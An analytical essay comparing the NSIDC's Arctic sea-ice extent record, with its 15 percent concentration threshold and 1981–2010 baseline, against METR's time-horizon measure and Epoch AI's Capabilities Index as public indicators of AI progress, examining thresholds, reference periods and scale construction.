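# Sea-ice extent as a model for a public indicator of AI progress

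## The two records: sea-ice extent and AI capability scores

Sea-ice extent is the total area of polar ocean where ice covers at least 15 percent of the surface. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) publishes the figure every day for the Arctic and the Antarctic, using a satellite record that began in 1978. Scientists, journalists and governments use it to describe how the polar regions are changing. People who follow artificial intelligence would like a similar, regularly published measure of how capable the best AI models are. The best known of several candidates, both new, are the time horizon, published by the research nonprofit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. NSIDC has spent decades on problems that METR and Epoch AI have met only recently, such as instruments that wear out and misleading single years, so its methods may be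 worth copying. But they may not carry over, because companies can train AI models with the tests in mind, whereas measuring ice does not change it.

Here, an indicator is a single published number that stands for something broader and that its publisher produces by the same procedure each time. Sea-ice extent fits this definition. Most readers are interested in what it shows about the climate, rather than in how many square kilometres of the Arctic Ocean carry ice on a given day. *Arctic Sea Ice* (2023), a technical note from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that a warmer climate leaves less sea ice, which makes extent a particularly sensitive indicator.

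### The ice and the satellites

Sea ice is frozen ocean water that forms, grows and melts at sea, unlike icebergs, which break off from ice on land. It also affects the climate it is used to indicate. According to NSIDC's *Sea Ice*, a page of basic facts, sea ice reflects 50 to 70 percent of the sun's energy, while the dark ocean reflects only about 6 percent. When ice melts, the water therefore absorbs more heat, which causes further warming.

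NSIDC belongs to the University of Colorado Boulder. It grew out of an archive for glacier research, which NSIDC's *What We Do* describes as essentially a special library in 1976. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) made it the national data center for snow and ice in 1982. It now stores satellite data for NASA and NOAA, provides the data for free, and employs scientists who study it.

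The satellites behind the extent figure carry passive microwave sensors, which detect the faint microwave radiation that the Earth emits. Water, ice and land each emit different amounts, as NSIDC's *What data do you use to study sea ice?* explains. The sensors work through the region's frequent cloud and six months of darkness, which would make an ordinary camera useless for much of the year. Researchers use the readings to estimate the sea-ice concentration, or the percentage of the water covered by ice, in grid cells about 25 kilometres across. They then calculate the extent by adding up the area of every cell with a concentration of at least 15 percent. The results go into a data set called the Sea Ice Index. The current edition, NSIDC's *Sea Ice Index, Version 4*, runs from 26 October 1978 to the present and combines data from several generations of sensor, the latest being Japan's AMSR2.

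Arctic sea ice grows through autumn and winter, reaches its maximum in March, and then shrinks until September. According to NSIDC, it covers an average of about 15.5 million square kilometres in late winter and 6.5 million at the end of summer. An area nearly the size of the United States therefore melts and refreezes every year. This seasonal change is much larger than the change from one year to the next, so scientists track the climate by comparing one March with other Marches, usually with their average for 1981 to 2010.

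Arctic sea ice reached its 2026 maximum extent on March 15, at 14.29 million square kilometres. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026) lists this as tied with 2025 for the lowest maximum in the 48-year record, because the 2025 figure was only slightly higher, at 14.31 million. The 2026 maximum was 1.36 million square kilometres below the 1981 to 2010 average, a difference of about twice the area of Texas.

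The minimum followed on September 12, at 4.60 million square kilometres. It tied with 2008, 2010 and 2025 for tenth lowest, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). But the 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years, from 2007 to 2026, so a middling year by recent standards would have been a record low in the 1990s. Using the same data, climate specialist Rick Thoman calculates in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) that the 2026 figure is nearly 15 percent below the minimum of any year before 2007, and that the typical minimum is now 34 percent below the average of the early 1980s.

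The Arctic record is a better template than the Antarctic one, because scientists already know fairly well what it means. Antarctic ice peaked on September 14 at 17.59 million square kilometres, the third-lowest winter peak on record, but for decades before that, its winter ice had been stable or increasing. In *‘Concerning’ low sea ice persists as Antarctic hits third-lowest winter peak* (Tandon, 2026), the polar scientist Lettie Roach says that how much of the recent change comes from human-caused warming is less clear in the Antarctic than in the Arctic, and that more years of observation are needed.

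An early NASA technical report, *Strengths and weaknesses of sea ice as a potential early indicator*, assessed sea ice against four properties that a good early indicator of climate change should have. The variable should show a large signal when the climate changes, be routinely measurable over the whole globe, have natural variations that are small and known well enough for a signal to stand out, and not lag far behind other climate variables. Sea ice did exceptionally well on measurability, thanks to microwave satellites. It did less well on the other three. Newer modelling had lowered the expected signal, and without a solid record from before the satellites, nobody could say how much the ice normally varied or how promptly it responded. The report concluded that sea ice was unlikely to be a definitive early indicator by itself any time soon.

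Much of what was missing then was a longer record. NSIDC now has almost 48 years of daily figures, and they clearly show the long decline. The AI record is much shorter. METR introduced its measure in March 2025, with scores for models going back to 2019. AI capability does very well on the first property on the NASA list, since the changes are enormous. On the third, knowledge of the normal ups and downs, it is about where sea ice was when NASA assessed it.

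### Benchmarks, and why they do not last

Researchers measure AI models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that let them compare models' scores directly. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench consists of real software faults for a model to repair. Public attention goes mainly to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, and that group changes every few months. An AI indicator therefore has to follow a series of different models, whereas NSIDC measures the same ocean year after year.

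The tests go out of date as well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI progress, cites scores above 90 percent on MMLU. It also reports that in a single year, results rose by almost 49 percentage points on GPQA and about 67 on SWE-bench. Scores are capped at 100 percent, so gains that large can't continue for many years. Once the best models all score near the top, a benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation, and someone has to write a harder one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months of their introduction. No single benchmark can therefore provide a long series like the microwave record, so anyone who wants one has to build it from tests that each cover only part of it.

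METR and Epoch AI have each found a way of doing that, and the two ways are quite different.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work through most of its tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times. Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length at which METR would expect it to succeed half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could manage tasks that take a human programmer about two seconds, and that GPT-5, from 2025, could manage tasks that take around three hours. That is about a 5,400-fold increase.

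The unit is simple but easily misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its results, spends much of its length correcting misunderstandings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended; a model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The tasks are nearly all about software and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. The human times are for somebody new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore still a long way from being able to do anyone's job.

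Even with those limits, the measured horizon has grown very fast. From 2019 to early 2025 it doubled about every seven months, possibly faster towards the end, by the estimate that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites. By May 2026 the best models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

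Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines existing scores from many benchmarks, 41 of them as of June 2026, to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. It relies on models that have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that an old model and a middle one have both taken an easy test, and that the middle model and a new one have both taken a hard test. The middle model's two results show how much harder the second test is, which lets Epoch AI place the old and new models on the same scale even though they have no test in common. Epoch AI does this across the whole collection at once, and a model earns a higher ECI score by doing better on harder benchmarks. When a test saturates, newer ones extend the scale upward.

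Sea-ice extent is measured in square kilometres, which readers can picture, and covers the whole Arctic Ocean. Each AI measure has only one of these advantages. The time horizon uses everyday units of time but covers a narrow range of work. The ECI covers a much wider range, but readers can't picture what a point on its scale represents.

### What the number is for, and how it goes wrong

METR's chart already has a large audience. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, said in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) that the time-horizon evaluations had "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community". People disagree about how the public, and governments in particular, should use such a chart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that indicators help decision-makers keep their assessments current and give them a shared vocabulary.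 It advises against using them as trip wires that automatically trigger a response, partly because AI has already passed several startling milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts capability scores to a much more demanding use. Leading AI companies have promised stronger safeguards if a model starts to speed up AI research, and the paper looks for a common form of that promise. One version would apply when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. To apply it, someone has to quantify progress, establish the trend, and compare the scores and release dates of a company's newest frontier model with those of the one before it. The paper acknowledges that benchmark scores are imperfect measures of capability, but finds no other workable basis for an objective figure.

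A false jump in the indicator causes a few weeks of confused commentary under the modest use, but under the strict use it could force a company to adopt costly safeguards for no reason, or hide a real acceleration. Two faults can produce such a jump.

Both records contain short-term noise. Wind and weather shift the ice edge from day to day, and a well-timed warm spell can produce a record low that is weak evidence about the climate. Walt Meier, a senior scientist at NSIDC, said of the 2026 maximum that one or two record low years "don't necessarily mean much by themselves"; they matter as part of the decline since 1979. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a new set of runs would give a somewhat different score. METR also has limited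 staff, skips some releases, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A quarter with few new scores may therefore reflect only METR's workload.

The other fault is a change of method. The US National Ice Center (USNIC), a separate body from NSIDC, also tracks the Arctic maximum, using different data at a different resolution. For the same winter, USNIC's *Arctic Sea Ice at Minimum and Maximum Extents (2025–2026)* (2026) gives 14.53 million square kilometres, averaged over March 6 to 8. Neither agency's figure is wrong, but they differ by 240,000 square kilometres, twelve times the gap between NSIDC's own figures for 2025 and 2026. A chart that switched sources partway through would therefore introduce a false change larger than the one it was meant to show.

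With AI the switch is hard to avoid, because models keep reaching the top of the tests. If an index averages two benchmarks, and the best model scores 90 and 80, the index is 85. When a new and much harder benchmark is added and the same model scores 15 on it, the index falls to about 62, although the model has not changed. The ECI exists largely to prevent this. METR's series has had milder versions of the problem. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, so METR had to build longer ones. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements. The April newsletter puts GPT-5 at around three hours, but one answer on METR's own page still gives about 2 hours 17 minutes. The larger set of tasks probably explains the difference.

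This matters more for the horizons of individual models than for the overall trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation tried, whereas accounting for failed human attempts raised individual models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The stable doubling time supports the trend only if METR treats every model in the same way, and in the wider record methods often change partway through a series. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data that forecasters use, found benchmark versions that did not keep the same scale, testing procedures that had changed, and repeated observations that relied on a handful of sources.

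People who build AI scales have so far looked mainly to educational testing, where examiners write new questions every year while keeping scores comparable. Nobody appears to have proposed the sea-ice record, or any other climate indicator, as a model for an AI metric. The comparison is an argument by analogy. NSIDC's methods were designed for ice, so each one needs its own justification before anyone applies it to AI.

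## What exactly is counted: thresholds, extent and area

NSIDC calculates sea-ice extent from microwave readings rather than measuring it directly, and one step of the calculation discards most of the information about how densely the ice is packed. METR similarly turns about a thousand attempts at software tasks into a number of hours. Both organisations apply a threshold to a continuous quantity. NSIDC uses 15 percent ice cover, and METR uses a 50 percent success rate.

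### From microwaves to square kilometres

The satellite sensor records brightness temperature, an indication of how much microwave energy a surface gives off. It takes separate readings for waves that vibrate vertically and horizontally. The vertical reading is much higher than the horizontal one over open water but not over sea ice, according to *Sea Ice Index, Version 4.0*, NSIDC's user guide to the data set, so a wide gap points to water.

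Many patches of ocean contain both ice and water. Meier and Stewart (2019), in *Assessing uncertainties in sea ice extent climate indicators*, describe the usual way to estimate how much of a patch is ice. Researchers establish what the sensor records over pure ice and over pure water, then interpolate between these reference values, called tie points. If the gap between the readings were 50 degrees over pure water and zero over pure ice, a patch with a gap of 20 degrees would be 60 percent ice. Real algorithms combine several channels but work on the same principle.

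Each cell in the grid has a sea-ice concentration. The cells are nominally 25 kilometres square, or 625 square kilometres, but a flat map distorts a round Earth, so their true areas in the northern grid range from 382 to 664 square kilometres. To get the daily extent, NSIDC adds up the true areas of all cells with a concentration of at least 15 percent. Each of these cells counts in full, however much open water it contains. The monthly extent is the average of the daily extents. To get the sea-ice area, NSIDC multiplies the true area of each counted cell by its concentration, then adds up the results.

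The satellites' orbits leave a hole around the North Pole where the sensors collect no data. NSIDC assumes that ice covers more than 15 percent of every cell in the hole, and adds the whole hole to the extent. It leaves the hole out of the area, because calculating area requires a measured concentration. The hole measured 1.19 million square kilometres under the first sensor, 0.31 million from August 1987 and 0.029 million from January 2008. The area series therefore jumps upward on both dates without any change in the ice, while the extent series does not. Without data, it is much safer to assume that a cell is above 15 percent than to estimate its exact concentration. The assumption may not hold forever, though, since NSIDC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Arctic sea ice* says that a summer with no ice at the pole has become more likely.

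### Why 15 percent

A 1991 study compared satellite measurements of ice concentration with sharper images taken from aircraft in March 1988. The ice edge in the aircraft images matched the line where the satellite data gave a concentration of 15 percent. NSIDC dates the common use of the 15 percent threshold to this study.

One month of flights is a narrow basis for a record of almost 48 years, and later checks have given more mixed results. The 15 percent line follows a compact ice edge fairly well, but where the ice thins out gradually over a long distance, NSIDC has found places with as much as 60 percent ice that the satellite products missed altogether. Thin ice, small floes and meltwater all lower the calculated concentration, as Meier and Stewart explain, so a cell can fall below the threshold while it still holds plenty of ice.

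Another, practical reason for the 15 percent cutoff is that it leaves the extent little affected by the weather filter, which researchers use to remove false ice from the data. Wind-roughened water and emission from the atmosphere can make open sea look partly frozen, and the filter detects this by comparing readings at two frequencies. It also removes some real ice, typically most of the ice below 15 percent concentration, according to *How do sea-ice concentrations from operational data compare with passive microwave estimates*. Below that level, the data depend heavily on the filter's settings.

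Neither reason explains why the threshold should be exactly 15 percent. *Sensitivity of Arctic Sea Ice Extent to Sea Ice Concentration Threshold Choice* (2020) notes that Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, has used 30 percent.

### What extent leaves out

Four cells of 625 square kilometres show how extent and area differ.

| Cell | Concentration | Counted in extent (sq km) | Counted in area (sq km) |
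|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 625 | 125 |
| C | 60% | 625 | 375 |
| D | 95% | 625 | 594 |
| Total | | 1,875 | 1,094 |

Suppose that cell B falls from 20 percent to 14. The extent drops to 1,250 square kilometres, a loss of a third, and the area drops to 969, a loss of about 11 percent. The ice that melted covered only 37.5 square kilometres, or about 3 percent of the ice in the four cells. The area figure also exaggerates the loss, because it too leaves out all the ice in any cell below 15 percent.

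The opposite error is also possible. If cell B stays at 20 percent and cells C and D both thin to 20 percent, the extent remains 1,875 square kilometres, although the area falls by about two thirds, to 375.

At the scale of the Arctic, the exaggerated losses mostly disappear. The 2026 winter maximum of 14.29 million square kilometres covers about 23,000 cells, so one cell crossing the threshold barely changes the total. Averaging over more cells does not reveal the hidden thinning, which could affect thousands of cells in the middle of the pack without changing the extent.

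NSIDC leads with extent, even though area seems a better measure of how much ice there is, because concentration readings are least reliable in summer, the season that attracts the most attention. Meltwater collects in ponds on top of the ice, which the sensor registers as open water. The usual estimate of the error in a cell's concentration is about 5 percentage points in winter and 15 in summer. If ponds make the algorithm return 80 percent for a cell with 95 percent ice, the measured area falls by 94 square kilometres although that ice is still there, while the extent doesn't change. The threshold therefore protects the extent from errors at concentrations well above 15 percent, but it also hides real declines in concentration there. NSIDC publishes both series in the same monthly files, so anyone can check whether they disagree.

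### How METR gets from attempts to hours

METR starts with a list of tasks, each with a human completion time and a record of how often a model succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite used for the chart that METR maintained up to May 2026.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reports that METR timed professionals on most of the longer tasks, in the same computing environment the AI models used. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. It dropped the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the ordinary average is two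 and a half hours and the geometric mean is two.

METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate. Both the human times and the expert estimates are rough. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four.

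The number of hours a task takes also depends on who does it. On a few jobs from METR's own software projects, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Readers therefore need to know whose hours are being counted, an ambiguity that doesn't arise with square kilometres of ocean.

METR then reduces every attempt to a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how far a model has reduced an error rate, and for these METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A model that falls just short gets the same zero as a model that achieves nothing. The pass mark works like NSIDC's 15 percent cutoff for a single cell, in that changes above or below the threshold don't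 show up unless they cross it.

From here the methods diverge. NSIDC adds up its cells, whereas METR fits a curve to the passes and fails. The curve is logistic, meaning that the predicted success rate slides from near 100 percent on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

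p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, the term in brackets is 0.25. Suppose two models have the same headline figure, a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. The first has a β of 1, so its 80 percent horizon is a quarter of that, or 3 hours. The second has a lower slope, with a β of 0.8, so its 80 percent horizon is about 2.1 hours. The second model is less dependable on short tasks but does better on very long ones. It has a 25 percent chance of completing a 48-hour task under the formula, against 20 percent for the first.

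Actual models differ by more than this. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and an 80 percent horizon of around 15 minutes, which implies a slope close to 1. In March 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but its figures imply an 80 percent horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. Someone who relied on the 12-hour figure to delegate a long afternoon's work would find that the model failed fairly often.

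### Why METR chose 50 percent

The case for 50 percent is mostly statistical. At that rate β drops out of the formula, so the horizon is h. Higher rates need far more data. METR calculated in January 2026 that a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. METR avoids high success rates because its data are poor there, much as NSIDC avoids concentrations below 15 percent.

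The sea-ice threshold is better justified than METR's, however. The 15 percent line roughly marks something a pilot could see, and METR has no equivalent of the aircraft flights to support its 50 percent line. Nothing in particular happens to a model's usefulness when its success rate passes 50 percent, and METR points out that some jobs are worth automating only at 98 percent or more.

The sea-ice method has another advantage, which comes from adding up cells rather than from the threshold. More ice in a cell can never reduce the extent, whereas better performance can reduce a time horizon. To demonstrate this, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower,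 which stretched it toward longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

METR could copy NSIDC more closely by just counting the tasks that a model usually passes. The count could never fall when a model improved, but it would depend entirely on which tasks METR happened to include. NSIDC's grid covers the whole ocean, and each cell has a known area. Tasks have no area, and there is no agreed map of all software work from which to sample them. METR already has to judge how much each task should count when it fits the curve, and it gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, dividing by the square root of the family's size. It regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. Fitting a curve reduces this problem because it puts tasks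 of different lengths on one scale, though it occasionally gives a perverse result.

### Does a fixed threshold do any harm?

People often defend an arbitrary threshold by arguing that it does no harm as long as nobody changes it, because any error in the level is the same every year and doesn't affect the trend. NSIDC defends its whole record this way, saying that the limitations of the microwave data affect each year equally.

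Under the time-horizon formula, the defence works if β is the same for all models. The 80 percent horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon, so both double at the same rate. More generally, the choice of a fixed threshold does not affect the trend if the pattern on either side of it stays the same, but if the pattern changes, the trend depends on where the threshold is set.

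*Sensitivity of Arctic Sea Ice Extent to Sea Ice Concentration Threshold Choice* tests this defence by recalculating the extent for 1979 to 2017 with thresholds from 5 to 85 percent. The defence holds up well for the September minimum. Raising the threshold from 15 to 25 percent lowers the minimum by up to 6 percent, but the long-term decline is nearly parallel. Small differences still add up over a long projection. A straight line fitted to the minimums of 1988 to 2017 falls below 1 million square kilometres, the usual definition of an ice-free Arctic, in 2053 with a 5 percent threshold and in 2044 with a 55 percent threshold.

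In June, however, higher thresholds show a clearly faster decline, and the study suggests surface melt as a reason. If melting increases over the years, more cells will have low calculated concentrations but remain above 15 percent, so a low threshold will capture too little of the change. For the winter maximum, higher thresholds show a slightly slower decline. Comparisons between neighbouring years are even more sensitive to the threshold. From 1986 to 1987, the annual minimum rose by about 17,000 square kilometres with a 10 percent threshold and fell by about 20,000 with a 20 percent one. Every threshold shows the Arctic losing ice, but the study concludes that the choice of threshold affects the trend.

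In the corresponding test for AI, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213. This close agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. METR has since cautioned that they are not independent estimates.

The later figures agree less well. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80 percent horizon grew between four and five times. Some of this difference is probably an artefact, because METR enlarged its task suite and corrected its statistical model between the two measurements, and Opus 4.6's slope is sensitive to those few failures on easy tasks. METR also found that using one slope for all AI systems better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, so some of the variation in slope may be noise.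 If the slopes are equal, the threshold makes no difference to the trend, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether they are.

Even if the slopes were equal, the scale itself would be a problem. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat range, a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way, just as a slight thaw moves the 15 percent line a long way where the ice edge is diffuse. A model's 50 and 80 percent horizons would also speed up at different times, as each one crossed that range.

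How METR measures human task times needs the same scrutiny. Using ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25 percent, but a uniform increase would not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found the doubling time stable, also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that varied with task length would be more serious because it could change the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, for example, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, only estimates, and METR acknowledges that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

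A fixed threshold is therefore safe only while someone keeps checking for changes above and below it. The area series allows this for sea ice, at least outside the melt season. METR plots the 80 percent horizon as well as the 50 percent one, which helps, but both come from the same fitted curve and can share its errors. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading the horizons alongside a plot of each model's success rate at every task length. Marking the observed pass rates on that plot as well would bring it closer to what NSIDC offers, since readers could then see an improvement on short or very long tasks even when the headline number did not change.

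## The reference period and the scale

A September extent of 4.60 million square kilometres means little to someone who doesn't know how much ice there usually is in September. NSIDC therefore also reports the anomaly, which is the difference from the average for the same time of year during its reference period, 1981 to 2010. AI measures need a standard of comparison too, and the ECI needs one more than most because its points mean nothing until Epoch AI ties them to particular models.

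### How NSIDC settled on 1981 to 2010

Until the middle of 2013, NSIDC compared the ice with its average for 1979–2000, the longest period available when it began monitoring. Meteorologists normally use 30 years. Once it had enough satellite data, NSIDC moved to 1981–2010, partly to match NOAA and the World Meteorological Organization and partly because users kept asking for a 30-year period, according to its *Sea Ice Index Baseline Period Change*. NOAA and its annual review of the region, the Arctic Report Card, have since moved to 1991–2020, but NSIDC has chosen to keep 1981–2010.

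Scott's *Why use the 1981 to 2010 average for sea ice?* gives NSIDC's reasons, starting with why an average is needed. Ice varies so much from year to year that a writer could exaggerate or play down the loss by choosing which single year to compare against. The record low of September 2005, for example, looked more dramatic next to 1980 than next to 1979.

NSIDC could also recalculate the average every year, using all the data so far. It would then compare 2011 with the average for 1979 to 2010, and 2012 with the average for 1979 to 2011. Because the two anomalies would be measured from different averages, nobody could tell from them alone how the two years compared. As the ice declined, each low year would also lower the average used for the next. If the ice shrank steadily, a sliding 30-year average would fall at the same speed, and the anomaly would stay constant.

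The choice of 30 years is more of a compromise. Five years would be too short to cover the usual range of conditions, as Scott explains, and the satellite record is not yet 50 years long. But a longer period is better only if conditions are stable. A 50-year average will be possible from late 2028, and it would include far more of the decline than the present 30-year average does.

NSIDC argues against using 1991 to 2020 because its average serves a different purpose from NOAA's. NOAA uses its averages to help people plan for the weather they are likely to get now, so recent data suit it better. NSIDC wants to show how far the ice has moved from its earlier state, and a later period would include more of the low years since 2000. The earlier period seems right for a record of long-term change, but the two organisations can report quite different anomalies for the same ice, and a reader who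 doesn't check the reference period may think they disagree about the measurements.

The same argument counts against the period NSIDC chose. *2013 Arctic sea ice minimum compared to the new "normal"*, an article on NOAA's Climate.gov site, points out that 1981 to 2010 includes three record lows, in 2002, 2005 and 2007. NSIDC's charts show a grey band of two standard deviations on either side of the average, which readers generally take as the normal range. Summer extents for most of the decade before 2013 fell outside the old band, but only those of 2007, 2011 and 2012 fell outside the new one, so the 2005 extent, a record low at the time, was now within the band.

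The band moved down with the average. It also widened, because a decline within the reference period counts as variation. If the ice shrank by 0.08 million square kilometres every year for 30 years, with no random ups and downs, the standard deviation of the 30 yearly values would still be about 0.69 million. The "normal" band would then extend almost 1.4 million either side of the average.

*Updating the sea ice baseline*, NSIDC's advance notice of the change, warned that the assumptions behind 30-year weather averages may not hold for sea ice. NSIDC then wrote in 2013 that a reference period should ideally have little or no trend, and that it was making the change "with some concern". The old period met that standard better, since it ended before most of the steep decline. NSIDC gave up some stability to match other climate records, and lost part of that benefit when NOAA moved to a later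 period. The best reason for keeping 1981 to 2010 now is that NSIDC has used it for 13 years, and another change would make its older reports harder to compare with new ones.

### What the 2013 change altered

NSIDC's *The Sea Ice Index Now Has a 30-year Baseline* reports that the new baseline changed the average and median lines on the charts, the anomaly maps, and the trends expressed in percent per decade. The extents, concentrations and areas did not change.

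Changing the reference period could have a large effect on a single month's anomaly. In June 2013 the ice averaged 11.58 million square kilometres. NSIDC's *A new normal for Arctic sea ice* (2013) reported this as 310,000 below the new average of 11.89 million. Measured against the old average of 12.16 million, the shortfall would have been 580,000, so the change almost halved the reported anomaly.

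The percentage trends, by contrast, became steeper. The reference average for September fell from 7.04 million square kilometres to 6.52 million. The ice was still shrinking by 91,400 square kilometres a year, but NSIDC now divided that loss by a smaller number, so the September trend went from −13.0 percent per decade to −14.0 percent.

We can see the two effects together by comparing a rounded September extent of 4.6 million square kilometres and a rounded loss of 0.08 million a year with an earlier, higher average and a later, lower one.

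| Reference average (million sq km) | Shortfall (million sq km) | Shortfall (%) | Trend (% per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 1.8 | 28 | −12.5 |
| 5.6 | 1.0 | 18 | −14.3 |

Moving to the later average makes the ice look closer to normal and its decline look faster. Someone could quote the 18 percent to reassure the public or the 14.3 percent to alarm it, and either would be a correct use of the same average. The loss in square kilometres a year is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the reference period.

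Roberts (2013), in *Changing the baseline*, reported another argument for the new period, that a longer average smooths out natural fluctuations and so shows the long-term decline more clearly. This is hard to accept, because the trend is identical under both periods and the longer average adds no evidence for it, though it does give a steadier standard for judging a single year. NSIDC's Walt Meier gave a better account in the same article, saying that "the essential scientific conclusions are the same" whichever reference is used.

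The change did remove one piece of information from the maps. In some winters, a tongue of ice called the Odden used to form off Greenland for a few weeks. The old median line included it, but it formed so rarely after 2000 that the new one does not. A reader who looks only at the current map would not know that the Odden was once normal.

None of this did lasting damage, because NSIDC did not change the underlying data and published the old and new averages side by side. It also offers an online tool that recalculates the anomalies for any period a user chooses, including 1979 to 2000.

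### A scale without a zero

Square kilometres exist independently of the reference period. With the ECI, Epoch AI has to create the unit as well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from the theory of educational testing:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and the function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59 percent and 72 percent.

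Epoch AI knows only the scores. It has to estimate C, D and α from them, linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one, and the scores can't determine the scale completely. Multiply every C and D by some positive number k, add any number s to both, and divide every α by k. The expression inside σ becomes

(α/k) × ((kC + s) − (kD + s)) = (α/k) × k(C − D) = α(C − D)

which is what it was before. For example, a model at 150 is 4.6 points above WeirdML's difficulty, and 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.368, which gives a score of 59 percent. Now double every capability and difficulty and subtract 250. The model is at 50 and the benchmark at 40.8, a gap of 9.2, and the slope is 0.04. The product is again 0.368, and the predicted score is again 59 percent. No benchmark result could ever show that one of these scales was right and the other wrong.

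The scale has two free parameters, the stretch k and the shift s, so Epoch AI has to fix two values. Ho and colleagues originally set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5's move from about 2.65 to 150 is almost entirely a change of units.

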